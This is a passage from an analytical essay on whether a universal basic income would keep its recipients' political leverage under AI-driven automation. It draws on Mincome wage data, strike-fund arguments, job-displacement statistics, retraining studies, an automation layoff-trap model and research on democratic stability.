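| Average number of recruits per firm | 1.94, then 1.10 | 1.41, then 1.39 |

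Fewer people applied for jobs, firms hired less, and those that did hire offered higher wages. One Dauphin employer complained on the form that the programme was "spoiling people rotten", and another complained that applicants would not train at reduced pay. If the payments had worked as a wage subsidy, wages should have fallen relative to the other towns.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Only one town had the payments, only one firm in five returned a usable form, and Calnitsky compares simple medians without testing whether chance could explain the gap. Many firms had no vacancies and skipped the wage questions, so the wage figures cover fewer firms than the totals do. Strangely, advertised wages in the comparison towns did not change in a year when new recruits' pay there rose 12 percent. Calnitsky prefers the advertised wages because they are more recent,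 but the 6-point gap in recruits' actual pay is probably the safer estimate.

He also found that labour market participation fell by 11 percentage points in Dauphin. The survey cannot separate the effect on wages of people leaving work, which makes staff scarce, from the effect of individuals bargaining harder. Either way, wages rose because Dauphin's businesses still needed staff.

Workers who refused one Dauphin employer could also hope to find another. In *The Mirage of Exit*, Simon Birnbaum and Jurgen De Wispelaere (2016) distinguish between kinds of exit. One of the more valuable is leaving a bad job for a better one, with the basic income covering the gap between them, but this requires better jobs to exist. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere doubt that exit would do much for the most vulnerable workers under present conditions, and think it might harm them.

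The power to leave a spouse does not depend on the price of labour, so this part of the case could still hold after automation. Violent crime in Dauphin, much of it assault within families, fell during the experiment. Calnitsky used a survey of married women to compare three explanations: less financial stress, women leaving bad marriages, and women having more say within marriages because they could leave. He found most support for less financial stress. The payments may well have made families safer, but there is little evidence that they did so by giving women bargaining power.

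### A permanent strike fund

Erik Olin Wright, the American Marxist sociologist who supervised Calnitsky's dissertation, argues in *Basic Income as a Socialist Project* (2006) that a generous UBI would strengthen workers as a class. To the extent that it made labour scarcer, both individual workers and unions would have more bargaining power. It would also be an "unconditional and inexhaustible strike fund". Strikers usually live on savings and union pay and have to return to work when these run out, but with a UBI they could stay out for as long as the government kept paying it.

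Wright explicitly assumes that the payment is high enough for a respectable, no-frills life and that it does not discourage workers or investors so much that it becomes unaffordable. Calnitsky adds that if nearly everyone stopped working, there would be no revenue to fund the payment.

Half a century ago, employers took seriously the idea that a guaranteed income could act as a strike fund. In 1970 Richard Nixon's Family Assistance Plan, a kind of guaranteed minimum income, came close to passing Congress. The National Association of Manufacturers offered its support if the payment was low and the work requirement strong, and asked Congress to exclude "anyone directly involved in a labor dispute". The US Chamber of Commerce, which spoke for smaller firms with large wage bills, opposed the plan, although 86.5 percent of respondents to its own poll had favoured it. Its general manager explained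 that the respondents had not realised the plan would guarantee an income. One Georgia congressman worried that nobody would be left to push wheelbarrows and press shirts. Calnitsky (2018), in *If the Work Requirement Is Strong*, concludes that business groups in both the US and Canada consistently opposed universal and unconditional versions, and that their apparent disagreements came partly from misunderstanding the proposals.

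This is good evidence that employers expected a guaranteed income to strengthen workers. Evidence that it lengthens strikes or helps workers win them is harder to find. Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income and Worker Power* (2021) suggested that the roughly $850 billion in cash that the government paid out during the pandemic might have contributed to the American strikes of autumn 2021. But employers were also badly short of staff that autumn, which would have encouraged strikes anyway.

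A strike fund lets workers hold out for longer, but it does not change what the employer loses each day. A month-long strike by a thousand workers from the top row of the wage table would cost their employer about $2 million, compared with about $50,000 for a thousand workers from the bottom row. The manufacturers' request also shows how easily a government could cut off this support, by adding a clause that excludes strikers from the payment.

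Some trade unionists worry that workers with a guaranteed income would no longer need unions. Wright replies that unions also deal with working conditions, technology and fair treatment in disputes, and that the extra capacity to fight would outweigh any loss of purpose. Calnitsky is less sure, because a UBI would strengthen workers against their unions as well as their bosses, and people who can manage alone may not bother to act together. He thinks it would probably help collective action overall, since desperate people would have less reason to break strikes, but he admits the net effect could be negative. He would support a UBI even then, because he values the freedom to quit a bad job for its own sake. This position is coherent, but it gives up the claim that the payment must increase recipients' power as a group.

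### The payment or the power first

The political theorists Alex Gourevitch and Lucas Stanczyk made the best-known objection from the left in *The Basic Income Illusion* (2018). They accept that a generous UBI might do much of what its supporters want, but argue that the supporters have the order wrong. A payment large enough to free people from employers would cost a great deal, and only a well-organised working class could make the powerful people who would have to fund it pay. A country that could win a generous UBI would therefore already have the movement that the UBI was supposed to create. In *Does Basic Income Assume a Can Opener?* (2018), Calnitsky takes the objection seriously but rejects central parts of it.

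Brishen Rogers, a labour-law scholar, made a similar point about the United States. He thought an egalitarian basic income would be impossible there "without changing the power structure".

Part of the disagreement is about cost. Gourevitch and Stanczyk put the gross cost of a poverty-line UBI at 26 percent of American national output and guessed a net cost of 10 to 13 percent. Widerquist calls the gross figure irrelevant, because someone who pays $10,000 more in tax and receives a $10,000 payment is no worse off. Using 2015 census data, he estimates the net cost at about 3 percent. A lower cost would make a UBI easier to win, but employers would still have another reason to resist it, because it would let their workers refuse jobs.

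Widerquist's better reply is that if rich people can see that a UBI threatens their power and will use their influence to defeat it, they will presumably do the same to stronger unions. He accuses Gourevitch and Stanczyk of "selective defeatism". Since a UBI would help people to unionise and strike, he wants it near the top of a labour movement's agenda.

Van Parijs and Vanderborght welcome stronger unions, and concede that a high UBI will be sustainable only if something limits the growing share of income that goes to owners of capital. They would start low, with a payment of perhaps half of what a couple receives in social assistance, and keep the existing means-tested benefits on top. They say that the freedom to refuse is a matter of degree, and the wage model supports this. In the model, a payment of only $200 would raise the wage in the top row by about $65, a third of the increase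 from $1,000. But nobody could strike for long on $200 a month, so Wright's argument would apply only once the payment had risen.

Calnitsky expects a small payment to grow because it would create its own supporters. Programmes that cover a few poor people are easy to cut, he argues, while those that cover almost everyone can become politically untouchable. Mincome's participants often despised welfare but saw their own payments neutrally, as a matter of needing money. His argument is the most direct answer to the claim that recipients could not defend the payment, because it relies on their number rather than the value of their work. However, Van Parijs and Vanderborght acknowledge that governments have occasionally turned universal child benefits into means-tested ones.

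Defenders also argue that free time would let people organise. Campaigns need people who can attend meetings and knock on doors, and workers with two jobs rarely can. Calnitsky suggests that some recipients would use their time for political projects, but his data are a weak test of this, because political activity was not among the listed reasons for not working. In the Winnipeg part of Mincome, which compared randomly chosen recipients with a control group, recipients became more likely to say that they were not working because of family care, education or simply not wanting to. The largest single increase, 5.9 percentage points, was in a category that combined labour disputes with low wages and a lack of available jobs, so it doesn't show how many were on strike.

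Organisers also need more than time. The workers who built trade unions had very little of it, but they could shut down a factory by striking. People living on a UBI in a fully automated economy would have plenty of time but no labour to withhold. They might still march, campaign and vote in large numbers, and whether that would be enough depends on how far governments respond to votes alone.

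## Whether people will stay in work

Many economists reject the argument at link 1, the claim that automation will permanently lower the demand for most people's labour. If employers continue to need most people, those people will not have to rely on votes alone for political influence.

### New work and a general substitute

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recounts that 90 percent of Americans lived on farms about 250 years ago. The share is now in the low single digits. Machines let a small part of the workforce grow the food, and because the amount of work in the economy wasn't fixed, everyone else moved to factories and later to offices.

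Economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning American think tank, find that faster productivity growth has not historically come with higher unemployment, and they expect the same of AI. In the late 1990s the internet sped up productivity growth, while unemployment fell low enough for most workers to get real pay rises. The economists argue that growing industries can make up for the jobs lost in others, as long as households, firms and governments together keep spending enough. They blame the slow wage growth since 1979 on employers' power and government policy. They concede that AI could still break the historical pattern.

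Amodei thinks AI will replace human workers more broadly than earlier machines did, and calls it "a general labor substitute for humans". Earlier machines replaced a narrow range of human abilities, so a farmhand could move to operating a factory machine. AI increasingly matches the full range of human mental abilities, so it will also be good at the new jobs that automation creates.

Amodei's other reasons mostly explain why the change would be hard to adapt to. Somebody who lost an entry-level job in finance could once have tried consulting or law, which need similar abilities, but AI may disrupt all three at once. AI also tends to overtake weaker performers before stronger ones, and weaker performers cannot easily retrain to become stronger. Workers used to fill the gaps in what a machine could do, but AI developers look for those gaps and train the next model to close them. Amodei also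 stresses speed, though he accepts that speed alone would not stop employment from eventually recovering.

The claim about breadth matters most, because if AI had lasting gaps, people could move into them however fast it improved elsewhere.

### Easier jobs, slow firms and human company

Automation can also open jobs to people who could not do them before. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue this in *The Turing Transformation* (Brookings, 2023), a reply to Brynjolfsson's "Turing trap" argument. Many jobs combine a task that few people can do with one that most people can. Before AI, firms in their model hire only skilled workers, because splitting the job between two people wastes too much effort. Once AI does the hard task, firms can hire anyone for the rest, and total pay rises because they now want to hire every available worker.

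Their best example is the taxi. London drivers used to study for three or four years to memorise the street map, which phones now provide for free. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but the number of people driving grew. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people were driving for Uber alone. The example depends on people still doing the driving. A firm that automated both navigation and driving would need neither taxi drivers nor Uber drivers, and Amodei lists driving among the jobs that machines will soon do.

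Slow adoption is another reason to expect work to last. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the technology. About a quarter of American workplaces use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and growth has slowed among those with fewer than ten staff. Amodei accepts that some companies will take years, which is why he gave a range of one to five years when he predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs. He expected AI to be capable of most jobs well before the end of that range. But he thinks slow adoption will only postpone job losses, because start-ups with few employees can take customers from firms that are slow to change. That delay would still give people longer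 to secure a payment while they have leverage.

Amodei does not expect physical jobs to stay safe from automation for long either, because AI can speed up the design of robots and then control them.

He is less sure about jobs in which customers want a human being. People may prefer a human nurse, teacher or musician even when a machine performs as well. But Amodei observes that many people already find AI more patient than a therapist, and he doubts that such jobs could occupy nearly everyone. People living on a UBI could also fill their days with real work that many might enjoy, paying one another for music lessons and haircuts. But if the teachers and barbers stopped working, the owners of the machines and the government would lose almost nothing, so this work could leave people without the leverage discussed in links 2 and 3.

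The last argument that people will stay in work relies on the law of comparative advantage. Even if AI did everything better than people, total output would be highest if AI concentrated on what it did best and left people the tasks where their disadvantage was smallest. Amodei replies that if AI were thousands of times more productive, the small cost of dealing with a person could exceed the gain from hiring one, and that even if people were hired, their wages might be very low. If AI could do a person's daily work for $2, for example, the job would pay at most $2 a day. Link 1 would still be true even if everyone had a job, because it concerns how much labour is worth.

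*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models a milder version with three groups: workers whom AI can replace, workers who help to build AI, and workers such as doctors and managers whom AI assists. The replaceable workers stay employed, but their wages fall as AI gets cheaper, even while the economy grows. The builders' wages rise faster than output, and the assisted workers' wages rise in line with it. The model cannot test link 1 because it assumes that AI never replaces the last two groups and that everyone finds some work. It does show why workers could lose a lot of bargaining power even while employment stays high.

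### The job figures

American unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, but this is weaker evidence against link 1 than it looks, because the rate counts only people who are looking for work and would miss workers who gave up. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The rate fell because some 178,000 people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. Retirement or lower immigration would also shrink the labour force, and the economist Carl Weinberg read the same figures as a sign that nearly everyone who wants a job has one.

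Hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year and prices rose 3.7 percent, so the average worker could buy slightly less. Jackson and Kanik's model predicts falling real wages for replaceable workers, but a year of high inflation can also lower real wages without AI.

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg notes that the count omits hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that AI did not cause. Andy Challenger, whose firm keeps a separate tally, said in April that companies were moving money from jobs to AI whether or not AI did the work. His firm recorded 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May, about 40 percent of that month's total, and 1,265 in October.

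AI has created work too. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend, although those jobs end when the buildings are finished. In June the bank used its model to estimate that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, which is small in a workforce of more than 160 million.

Goldman thinks the larger effect is still to come. It forecasts that AI could displace about 9 percent of workers, and that the layoffs will probably wait for a recession, because companies have tended to save automation cuts for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If so, a year with few layoffs during an expansion is weak evidence that AI won't displace many workers. Displacement on that scale would hurt, since workers who lose jobs to AI already take about five weeks longer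 to find another, often one that AI also threatens (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). But if ten in eleven workers keep their jobs and the rest eventually find new ones, the country still needs most people's labour.

### The youngest workers

The clearest warning concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two groups most exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Relative to November 2022 levels, young people's employment in the most exposed groups was therefore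 19 percent lower than in the others. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier.

Older workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them, not to help with them.

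The authors do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of it predates ChatGPT, it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Two other findings support AI as a cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested the pattern with public data. They measured how far young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen behind their employment elsewhere, then subtracted the equivalent gap for older workers. The remaining shortfall was about 16 percent. It had been between 15 and 18 percent in the same industries after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI was in use. But older workers also lost jobs in exposed industries in those recessions,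 while this time they seem to have kept them. The result also depends on how the data are weighted. In a household survey, the shortfall was 12 percent, but it fell to 2 percent, not statistically different from zero, when Meng and Chen changed the weighting.

Studies that look directly at firms using AI have had mixed results. Meng and Chen cite American evidence that firms adopting AI hired fewer juniors, a Danish study that found no such decline, and another study that linked the use of an AI coding assistant to more entry-level hiring of software engineers. So far, AI may well be making it harder to start a career in some occupations, but that is very different from employers not needing most people.

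Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can write down, and makes tacit knowledge, which comes from experience, more valuable. Beginners have mostly codified knowledge, so if they are right, this counts against the hope that AI will favour the less skilled. Firms that stop hiring beginners will eventually run short of experienced staff, and will then have to train people again or automate the senior jobs too.

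### Retraining

Governments usually try retraining before income support, as Germany's digital minister proposes to do. In the United States, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act pays for courses for people who need work. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) followed 1.6 million spells of this training between 2012 and 2023, and compared the trainees' later earnings with those of similar people who received only help with their job search. Trainees whose previous jobs were most exposed to AI were typically customer service staff, cashiers and office clerks, one of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025). Those whose jobs were least exposed had been movers, industrial truck drivers and packagers.

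Both groups gained from training, though exposed workers gained 25 percent less. Exposed workers who followed the popular advice to learn to work with AI, by training for jobs that use a lot of it, gained on average 29 percent less than those who took more general courses.

In a revised version with 1.9 million spells up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that exposed workers' gains from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. They attribute this mainly to people moving into less exposed jobs, and less to courses that teach skills AI makes more valuable. At $3,000 a quarter, a $12,000 course would pay for itself in a year, compared with three years at $1,000. The method probably overstates the courses' benefits somewhat, because people who sign up for months of training may be more determined than those who only want job leads, a difference that earnings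 records do not capture.

Randomised trials avoid that problem. Lawrence Katz, an economist at Harvard, and colleagues reviewed trials of American programmes that train low-wage applicants for jobs in one sector, such as health care or information technology. Participants earned substantially more afterwards, largely because they moved into better-paid industries and occupations. But the programmes screen applicants, so the results may not apply to people who would find retraining hardest.

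According to *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, 23.9 million of the 34.7 million Americans in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI have an above-average capacity to manage a change of job, while the other 10.8 million do not.

All these results come from an economy with plenty of vacancies. When jobs are scarce, training can look successful in an evaluation even if it creates no jobs. Suppose 100 people are looking for work and employers have only 60 jobs, each paying $4,000 a month. If a government trains 50 of the people and employers prefer them, all 50 will be hired and the untrained 50 will compete for the remaining ten jobs. Trainees will earn $4,000 on average and the others $800, so the course will seem to raise earnings by $3,200 a month, even though 60 people have jobs with or without it.

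The first version of the study by Hyman and colleagues contains a hint of this, since the gains came mostly from the years when employers were shortest of staff. The Economic Policy Institute makes a similar point about the 2010s, when hiring software rejected people who had been out of work for six months. Banning the practice would have given some of them jobs at the expense of other unemployed people, because there were too few jobs. The remedy then was more spending, which leads firms to hire. Under labour-replacing AI that remedy would fail as well, because firms would meet the extra demand with more machines.

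As preparation for work, schooling has a similar weakness. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe codified knowledge as "the core of formal education", and it is also what AI reproduces best. If that explains why the employment gap they find shrinks when they account for education, more years of the same schooling would not protect young people. Practical experience might, but people acquire it in the entry-level jobs that firms are cutting.

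### Why firms might automate too much

Retraining prepares workers for the jobs that exist, but policy can also affect how many jobs firms automate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models competing firms that automate more than is good even for their own profits, because the workers they displace are also customers.

In a dollar version of their illustrative ratios, seven firms each pay $4,000 a month per worker, and AI can do a worker's job for $1,200, which saves $2,800. A displaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost wage from new work or benefits, and so loses $2,800. The worker would have spent half of that, $1,400, on the seven firms' products. The firm that automated the job bears only a seventh of the lost sales, or $200, and its rivals bear the other $1,200. Fitting AI to a firm's tasks costs almost nothing for the easiest and up to $4,000 for the hardest.

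A firm deciding alone keeps automating until the next task would cost $2,600 to convert, which happens at 65 percent of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $1,400 of lost sales and stop at 35 percent. All seven would make more profit, but an agreement would not last, because each firm makes more by automating 65 percent of its tasks, whatever the others do.

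The model gives these results for different policies:

| Policy | Share of tasks each firm automates | Share that would maximise the firms' joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| UBI | 65% | 35% |
| State pays each displaced worker $1,400 | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Firm pays each displaced worker $1,400 | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| Tax of $1,200 on each automated task, returned to firms as a lump sum | 35% | 35% |

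A UBI doesn't change a firm's incentive to automate, because people receive it whether or not they lose their jobs. It raises each firm's sales by a fixed amount, however much the firm automates. The payment still makes workers better off, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see it as a complement to the tax. They add that higher profits might attract new firms. Each firm would then bear a smaller share of the lost sales and automate slightly more.

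Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take worse jobs, is an example of the state's payment in the third row. Because it goes only to people who lose work, it replaces some of the spending that automation destroys. This halves the gap between how much firms automate and how much would suit them jointly, but it does so by making automation less harmful, and firms automate a little more than before. This gives some support to Liu's worry that employers would dismiss people more readily if the state looked after them, though the effect is small and comes from targeted support, not from a UBI.

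Severance pay gives the displaced worker the same money, but the firm pays it. Dismissing a worker then saves the firm $1,400 a month instead of $2,800, so firms automate about half as much. Workers are also more likely to win severance while employers still need them.

The model has one industry and one period, and in its basic form the owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. When the authors let owners spend some, the excess shrinks. The model also leaves out how much more people could buy if AI made goods cheaper, and the authors acknowledge that too few workers have been displaced so far for the effect to be visible. The difference between the policies is more robust than the percentages. A UBI goes to everyone, so it cannot discourage a firm from automating any particular job and would do nothing to keep link 1 from coming true.

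### Who would pay for schools

Carvalho predicts, as do Drago and Laine, that governments would stop funding schools in a world without work. This assumes that governments built schools mainly to produce skills.

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan disputes that history in *Raised to Obey* (2024). She argues that governments in Europe and Latin America created mass primary schooling largely to teach obedience, and often expanded it after rebellions and civil wars frightened them. After Chile's civil war of 1859, for example, the central government expanded primary schooling in the provinces that had rebelled. On this account, rulers wanted schools for a reason that had little to do with employers, and they could still have that reason if workers were no longer needed.

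Her evidence weakens the prediction that schools would close, but it gives little reassurance to people living on a payment. It better explains why governments began to fund primary schools than why they now spend heavily on universities and vocational courses, where teaching skills is a more plausible motive. A government that feared its citizens less because it had automated police and surveillance would also have less need to teach them obedience. If it kept schools open for that purpose, it would have no reason to teach children how to organise or challenge officials, which people who depended on a state payment would most need to know.

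## The case that democratic institutions will hold

If machines took over most paid work, people living on a UBI would still be citizens. They could vote, join parties, take the government to court and read newspapers that criticised it. None of this requires a job. People who trust democratic institutions therefore deny link 3, the claim that votes and legal rights cannot replace the influence people have because others need them.

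### Votes and the power to tax

A commenter on *The benevolence of the butcher* made an early version of this argument. The commenter had pointed out that states collect taxes by threatening force, but also asked why a king's subjects mostly obeyed him when they could have ignored him. The commenter thought a democracy would be more stable than a monarchy even if labour were worth nothing, because few people can plausibly claim a right to replace an elected government and elections settle who comes next.

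The post's author answered that subjects did depose kings who lost their trust, and that feudalism ended once industry and firearms had made it obsolete. AGI might make capitalist democracy obsolete too. But feudalism took centuries to disappear, so the comparison is little help in judging whether a democracy could protect a basic income for fifty years.

The commenter accepted that democracies would have to change. Once armies were automated, laws and formal chains of command would have to protect against coups, as soldiers who disobey orders do now. Governments tax capital gains inefficiently and raise little from them, and the commenter doubted that they would reform these taxes before AI forced them to. Without reform, the typical person's income could fall far below the average.

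Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, make a much fuller case that markets and elections can cope with advanced AI. They expect that if AI displaced most workers, a majority of voters would demand redistribution because they do not want to starve. Even if one private company owned all the AI, a government backed by that majority could easily expropriate the company or regulate it heavily. Growth would slow, but ordinary voters would still receive a great deal. They consider this arrangement stable as long as a small minority of voters generates most of the wealth.

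The argument draws on selectorate theory, a model in which leaders want to stay in power and need a certain number of supporters to do so. Suppose a country has 1,000 adults and its leader has $1 million to spend. A dictator who needs ten supporters can give each of them $100,000. An elected leader who needs 501 votes can give each of those voters only about $2,000, and would do better to spend the million on clean water if that is worth $3,000 to each adult. Leaders who need many supporters therefore tend to provide public goods, which everyone can use at once.

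The theory is less reassuring about a UBI, because cash is not a public good. If the elected leader shared the $1 million equally among all 1,000 people, each would get $1,000, but limiting the payment to 501 of them would give each recipient nearly twice as much. A majority of voters could therefore protect its own payments while cutting off everyone else. Voters who were unsure whether the next majority would include them might still prefer to pay everyone.

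Goldstein and Salib also offer an answer to the commitment problem in link 4, using a model by James Robinson and Daron Acemoglu, the economist who compared UBI to bread and circuses. In the model, a rich elite sets taxes and the poor can revolt. When a revolt looks likely, the elite would rather share its wealth than fight, but the poor don't believe its promises because they expect it to stop sharing once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because the typical voter then sets the tax rate even when no revolt is likely, and taking the vote back would require a coup or very broad consent. On this account, a UBI that most voters want would not depend on the elite's goodwill.

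However, the elite in the model gives up control only because it fears a revolt. If automated police removed that fear, it might risk a coup. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology could also make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens to threaten the state, and that AI agents with goals of their own might want redistribution too. But a state in which any citizen could build such a weapon would have a strong reason to watch everybody, and AI agents that wanted wealth might compete with people for it.

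Goldstein and Salib also doubt Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that a state funded by taxes on AI would have little reason to represent its citizens. They argue that such a state would still depend on the people who own the AI, who could refuse to pay taxes or shut down production, much as workers can strike. But people who lived on a basic income and owned no AI would not have this leverage. Goldstein and Salib expect generous redistribution to spread ownership more widely. People would therefore need enough influence to win that redistribution before they had the leverage that ownership brings.

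Votes could also lose value if AI systems could vote. Goldstein and Salib, who think AI agents with their own goals should have some legal rights, warn that whoever paid for the most computing power could create the most voters and buy elections. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that only act for a particular person, or limiting AI votes to a fixed share of the total.

Courts also protect people whether or not they have jobs, but Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that courts can restrain AI. The law classes what people and companies do as legal or illegal. Autonomous AI agents are not legal persons and do not respond to the threat of punishment, so in Veitch's view their actions fall into neither category, and even a very strict state could not hold the agents to account.

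This argument is about what AI agents do, but a parliament or a ministry would be the one to cut a UBI, and courts know how to deal with those. Veitch's practical points, which come from Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, are more relevant. AI systems have already modelled ways to avoid tax, and large companies can move between countries while enforcement is split among many small agencies. Tax avoidance would leave less money for a UBI. Governments also buy surveillance and security systems from these companies, and trade-secret laws then hide how the systems work. That secrecy would make it harder for a judge or a journalist to find out why an automated system had stopped paying someone.

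### How often rich democracies fall

The best-known evidence that rich countries keep their democracies comes from *Modernization* (1997), in which the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi followed 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. Democracies with an average income below $1,000 had an expected life of about eight years. No democracy fell in a country with an average income above $6,055, which was Argentina's in 1975, the year before its army seized power. These are 1985 dollars, so the Argentine figure is roughly $18,000 in today's money. Of the 69 democracies at or below Argentina's income level, 39 collapsed, while the 32 richer ones lasted a combined 736 years.

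That record is impressive, but it cannot show that the risk is zero. If each rich democracy had a 0.4 percent chance of collapsing each year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no collapse in 736 years, combined across countries. Over fifty years, the same annual risk would give each country about an 18 percent chance of collapse.

Przeworski's *Democracy as an Equilibrium* (2005) offers an explanation for why democracy survives in rich countries. The side that loses an election can either accept the result or fight to impose a dictatorship, and in a rich country people have too much to lose by fighting. This could also apply to people on a generous UBI, because it depends on their being comfortable rather than employed. A high average income doesn't guarantee that comfort, however, since most people in the country could still be poor.

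Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* gives a reason to worry about this. It describes research on the UK, where the highest-paid workers own the most wealth and get the smallest share of their income from wages. AI is also more likely to assist than replace them, so they would be best placed to gain from it, and inequality would probably widen.

Acemoglu, Robinson and two colleagues doubted that income protects democracy. In *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* (2009), they compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as their colonial history. Income was then no longer linked to democracy or to the chance that a democracy would fall. They concluded that events long ago had set some countries on a path towards both wealth and democracy. If they are right, a poor country cannot rely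 on growth to protect its elections, but a country such as Sweden is already far along that path and would presumably stay on it if automation changed its economy.

None of these studies could include a democracy with labour-replacing AI. Most of the rich countries in the samples were rich because their people's work was productive, so the data cannot separate the effect of being rich from the effect of needing workers. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, is a partial exception.

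A democracy can also decay without a coup. The V-Dem Institute, which scores countries using expert ratings, stopped classing Hungary as a democracy in its 2020 report, although Hungary was far richer than Argentina had been in 1975. Viktor Orbán's government had won elections and then used its majority to rewrite the electoral rules and bring much of the press under the ownership of its allies. In its 2025 report, V-Dem counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies were more numerous.

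Hungary is a difficult case for both sides, because its institutions failed while the economy badly needed workers. Employers were so short of staff in December 2018 that parliament let them ask for up to 400 hours of overtime a year instead of 250. Thousands of people protested, but the president signed the law. If link 2 is correct and being needed gives people reliable influence over government, Hungarians should have had a lot of influence.

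Voters can sometimes reverse damage to democratic institutions. In Poland, a government that had weakened the courts lost power after the 2023 election. Goldstein and Salib value democracy partly because it allows such corrections when voters know only that things are going badly, not which policy would be best. People whose payment bought less food every year would know that. They would still need an election that could remove the government, and a party willing to raise the payment.

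### Voters who have stopped working

Pensioners have no employer to bargain with, but governments are still reluctant to upset them. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell argues that Social Security, the American state pension, helped to turn older people from the worst-off age group into the most politically active one. The pension gave them money and made retirement possible, which gave them time. It also gave them a reason to follow what the government did, and gave parties and lobby groups a reason to organise them.

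The effect was strongest among poorer pensioners, who rely most on Social Security. Better-off Americans usually take more part in politics, but Campbell found that poorer pensioners were more likely to act when Social Security was at stake. Older people's turnout remains high. In the 2020 presidential election, 76 percent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 percent of those aged 18 to 24, according to the US Census Bureau.

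Campbell's evidence is about participation, but the programme's history suggests influence too. In May 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration proposed reducing the pension of people who retired at 62 from 80 percent of the full amount to 55 percent. Within days, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against the plan. Congress did cut the programme two years later, when its trust fund was close to running out. The largest cut raised the full pension age from 65 to 67 and affected nobody older than 45 at the time. People already retired lost much less.

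The official poverty rate among Americans over 65 fell from 35 percent in 1959 to about 10 percent. Among children, who cannot vote, it fell from 27 percent to about 15 percent. Voting is only one possible reason for the difference, but the value of older people's labour does not easily explain it.

Pensioners have advantages that people on a UBI might lack. Most worked and paid into the system for decades, so other voters see their pensions as earned, and today's workers expect to need a pension too. In a country where nobody had worked for thirty years, no recipient could point to past contributions, and the owners of the machines would not expect to need the payment themselves.

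Pensioners, however, are only about a fifth of the American population, whereas everyone would receive a UBI, so recipients would not need sympathetic workers to outvote the people who paid for it. Pensioners' political influence refutes the strong form of link 3, that votes give no influence without economic leverage. The weak form could still be true, because pensioners have never had to defend their income against a few people who owned most of the economy.

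### Whose wishes governments follow

If ordinary voters already have little influence, keeping the vote would not protect them much. In a well-known paper, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that average citizens have little independent influence on US government policy. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in federal policy and recorded whether the government made each change within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of people in the middle of the income distribution, people at the 90th percentile and major interest groups.

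Middle-income people's opinions seemed to matter when Gilens and Page analysed them alone. When affluent people and interest groups were included in the same analysis, the middle group's influence was close to zero, while the other two groups each had a good deal. The government made about 18 percent of the changes that a fifth of affluent people favoured, and 45 percent of those that four-fifths favoured.

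Middle-income and affluent people mostly wanted the same policies, which makes it hard to tell whose opinions influenced the outcome. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, examined the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle-income group 47 percent. The difference is small, but counting wins this way treats a minor regulation and a large tax cut as equally important.

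Neither study measures the influence of the very rich. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012, usually from two professional salaries. Automation would threaten those salaries too, so the people whose opinions seemed to count most might want a UBI as much as everyone else. The opposition would come from a much smaller, richer group, whose views national surveys barely capture.

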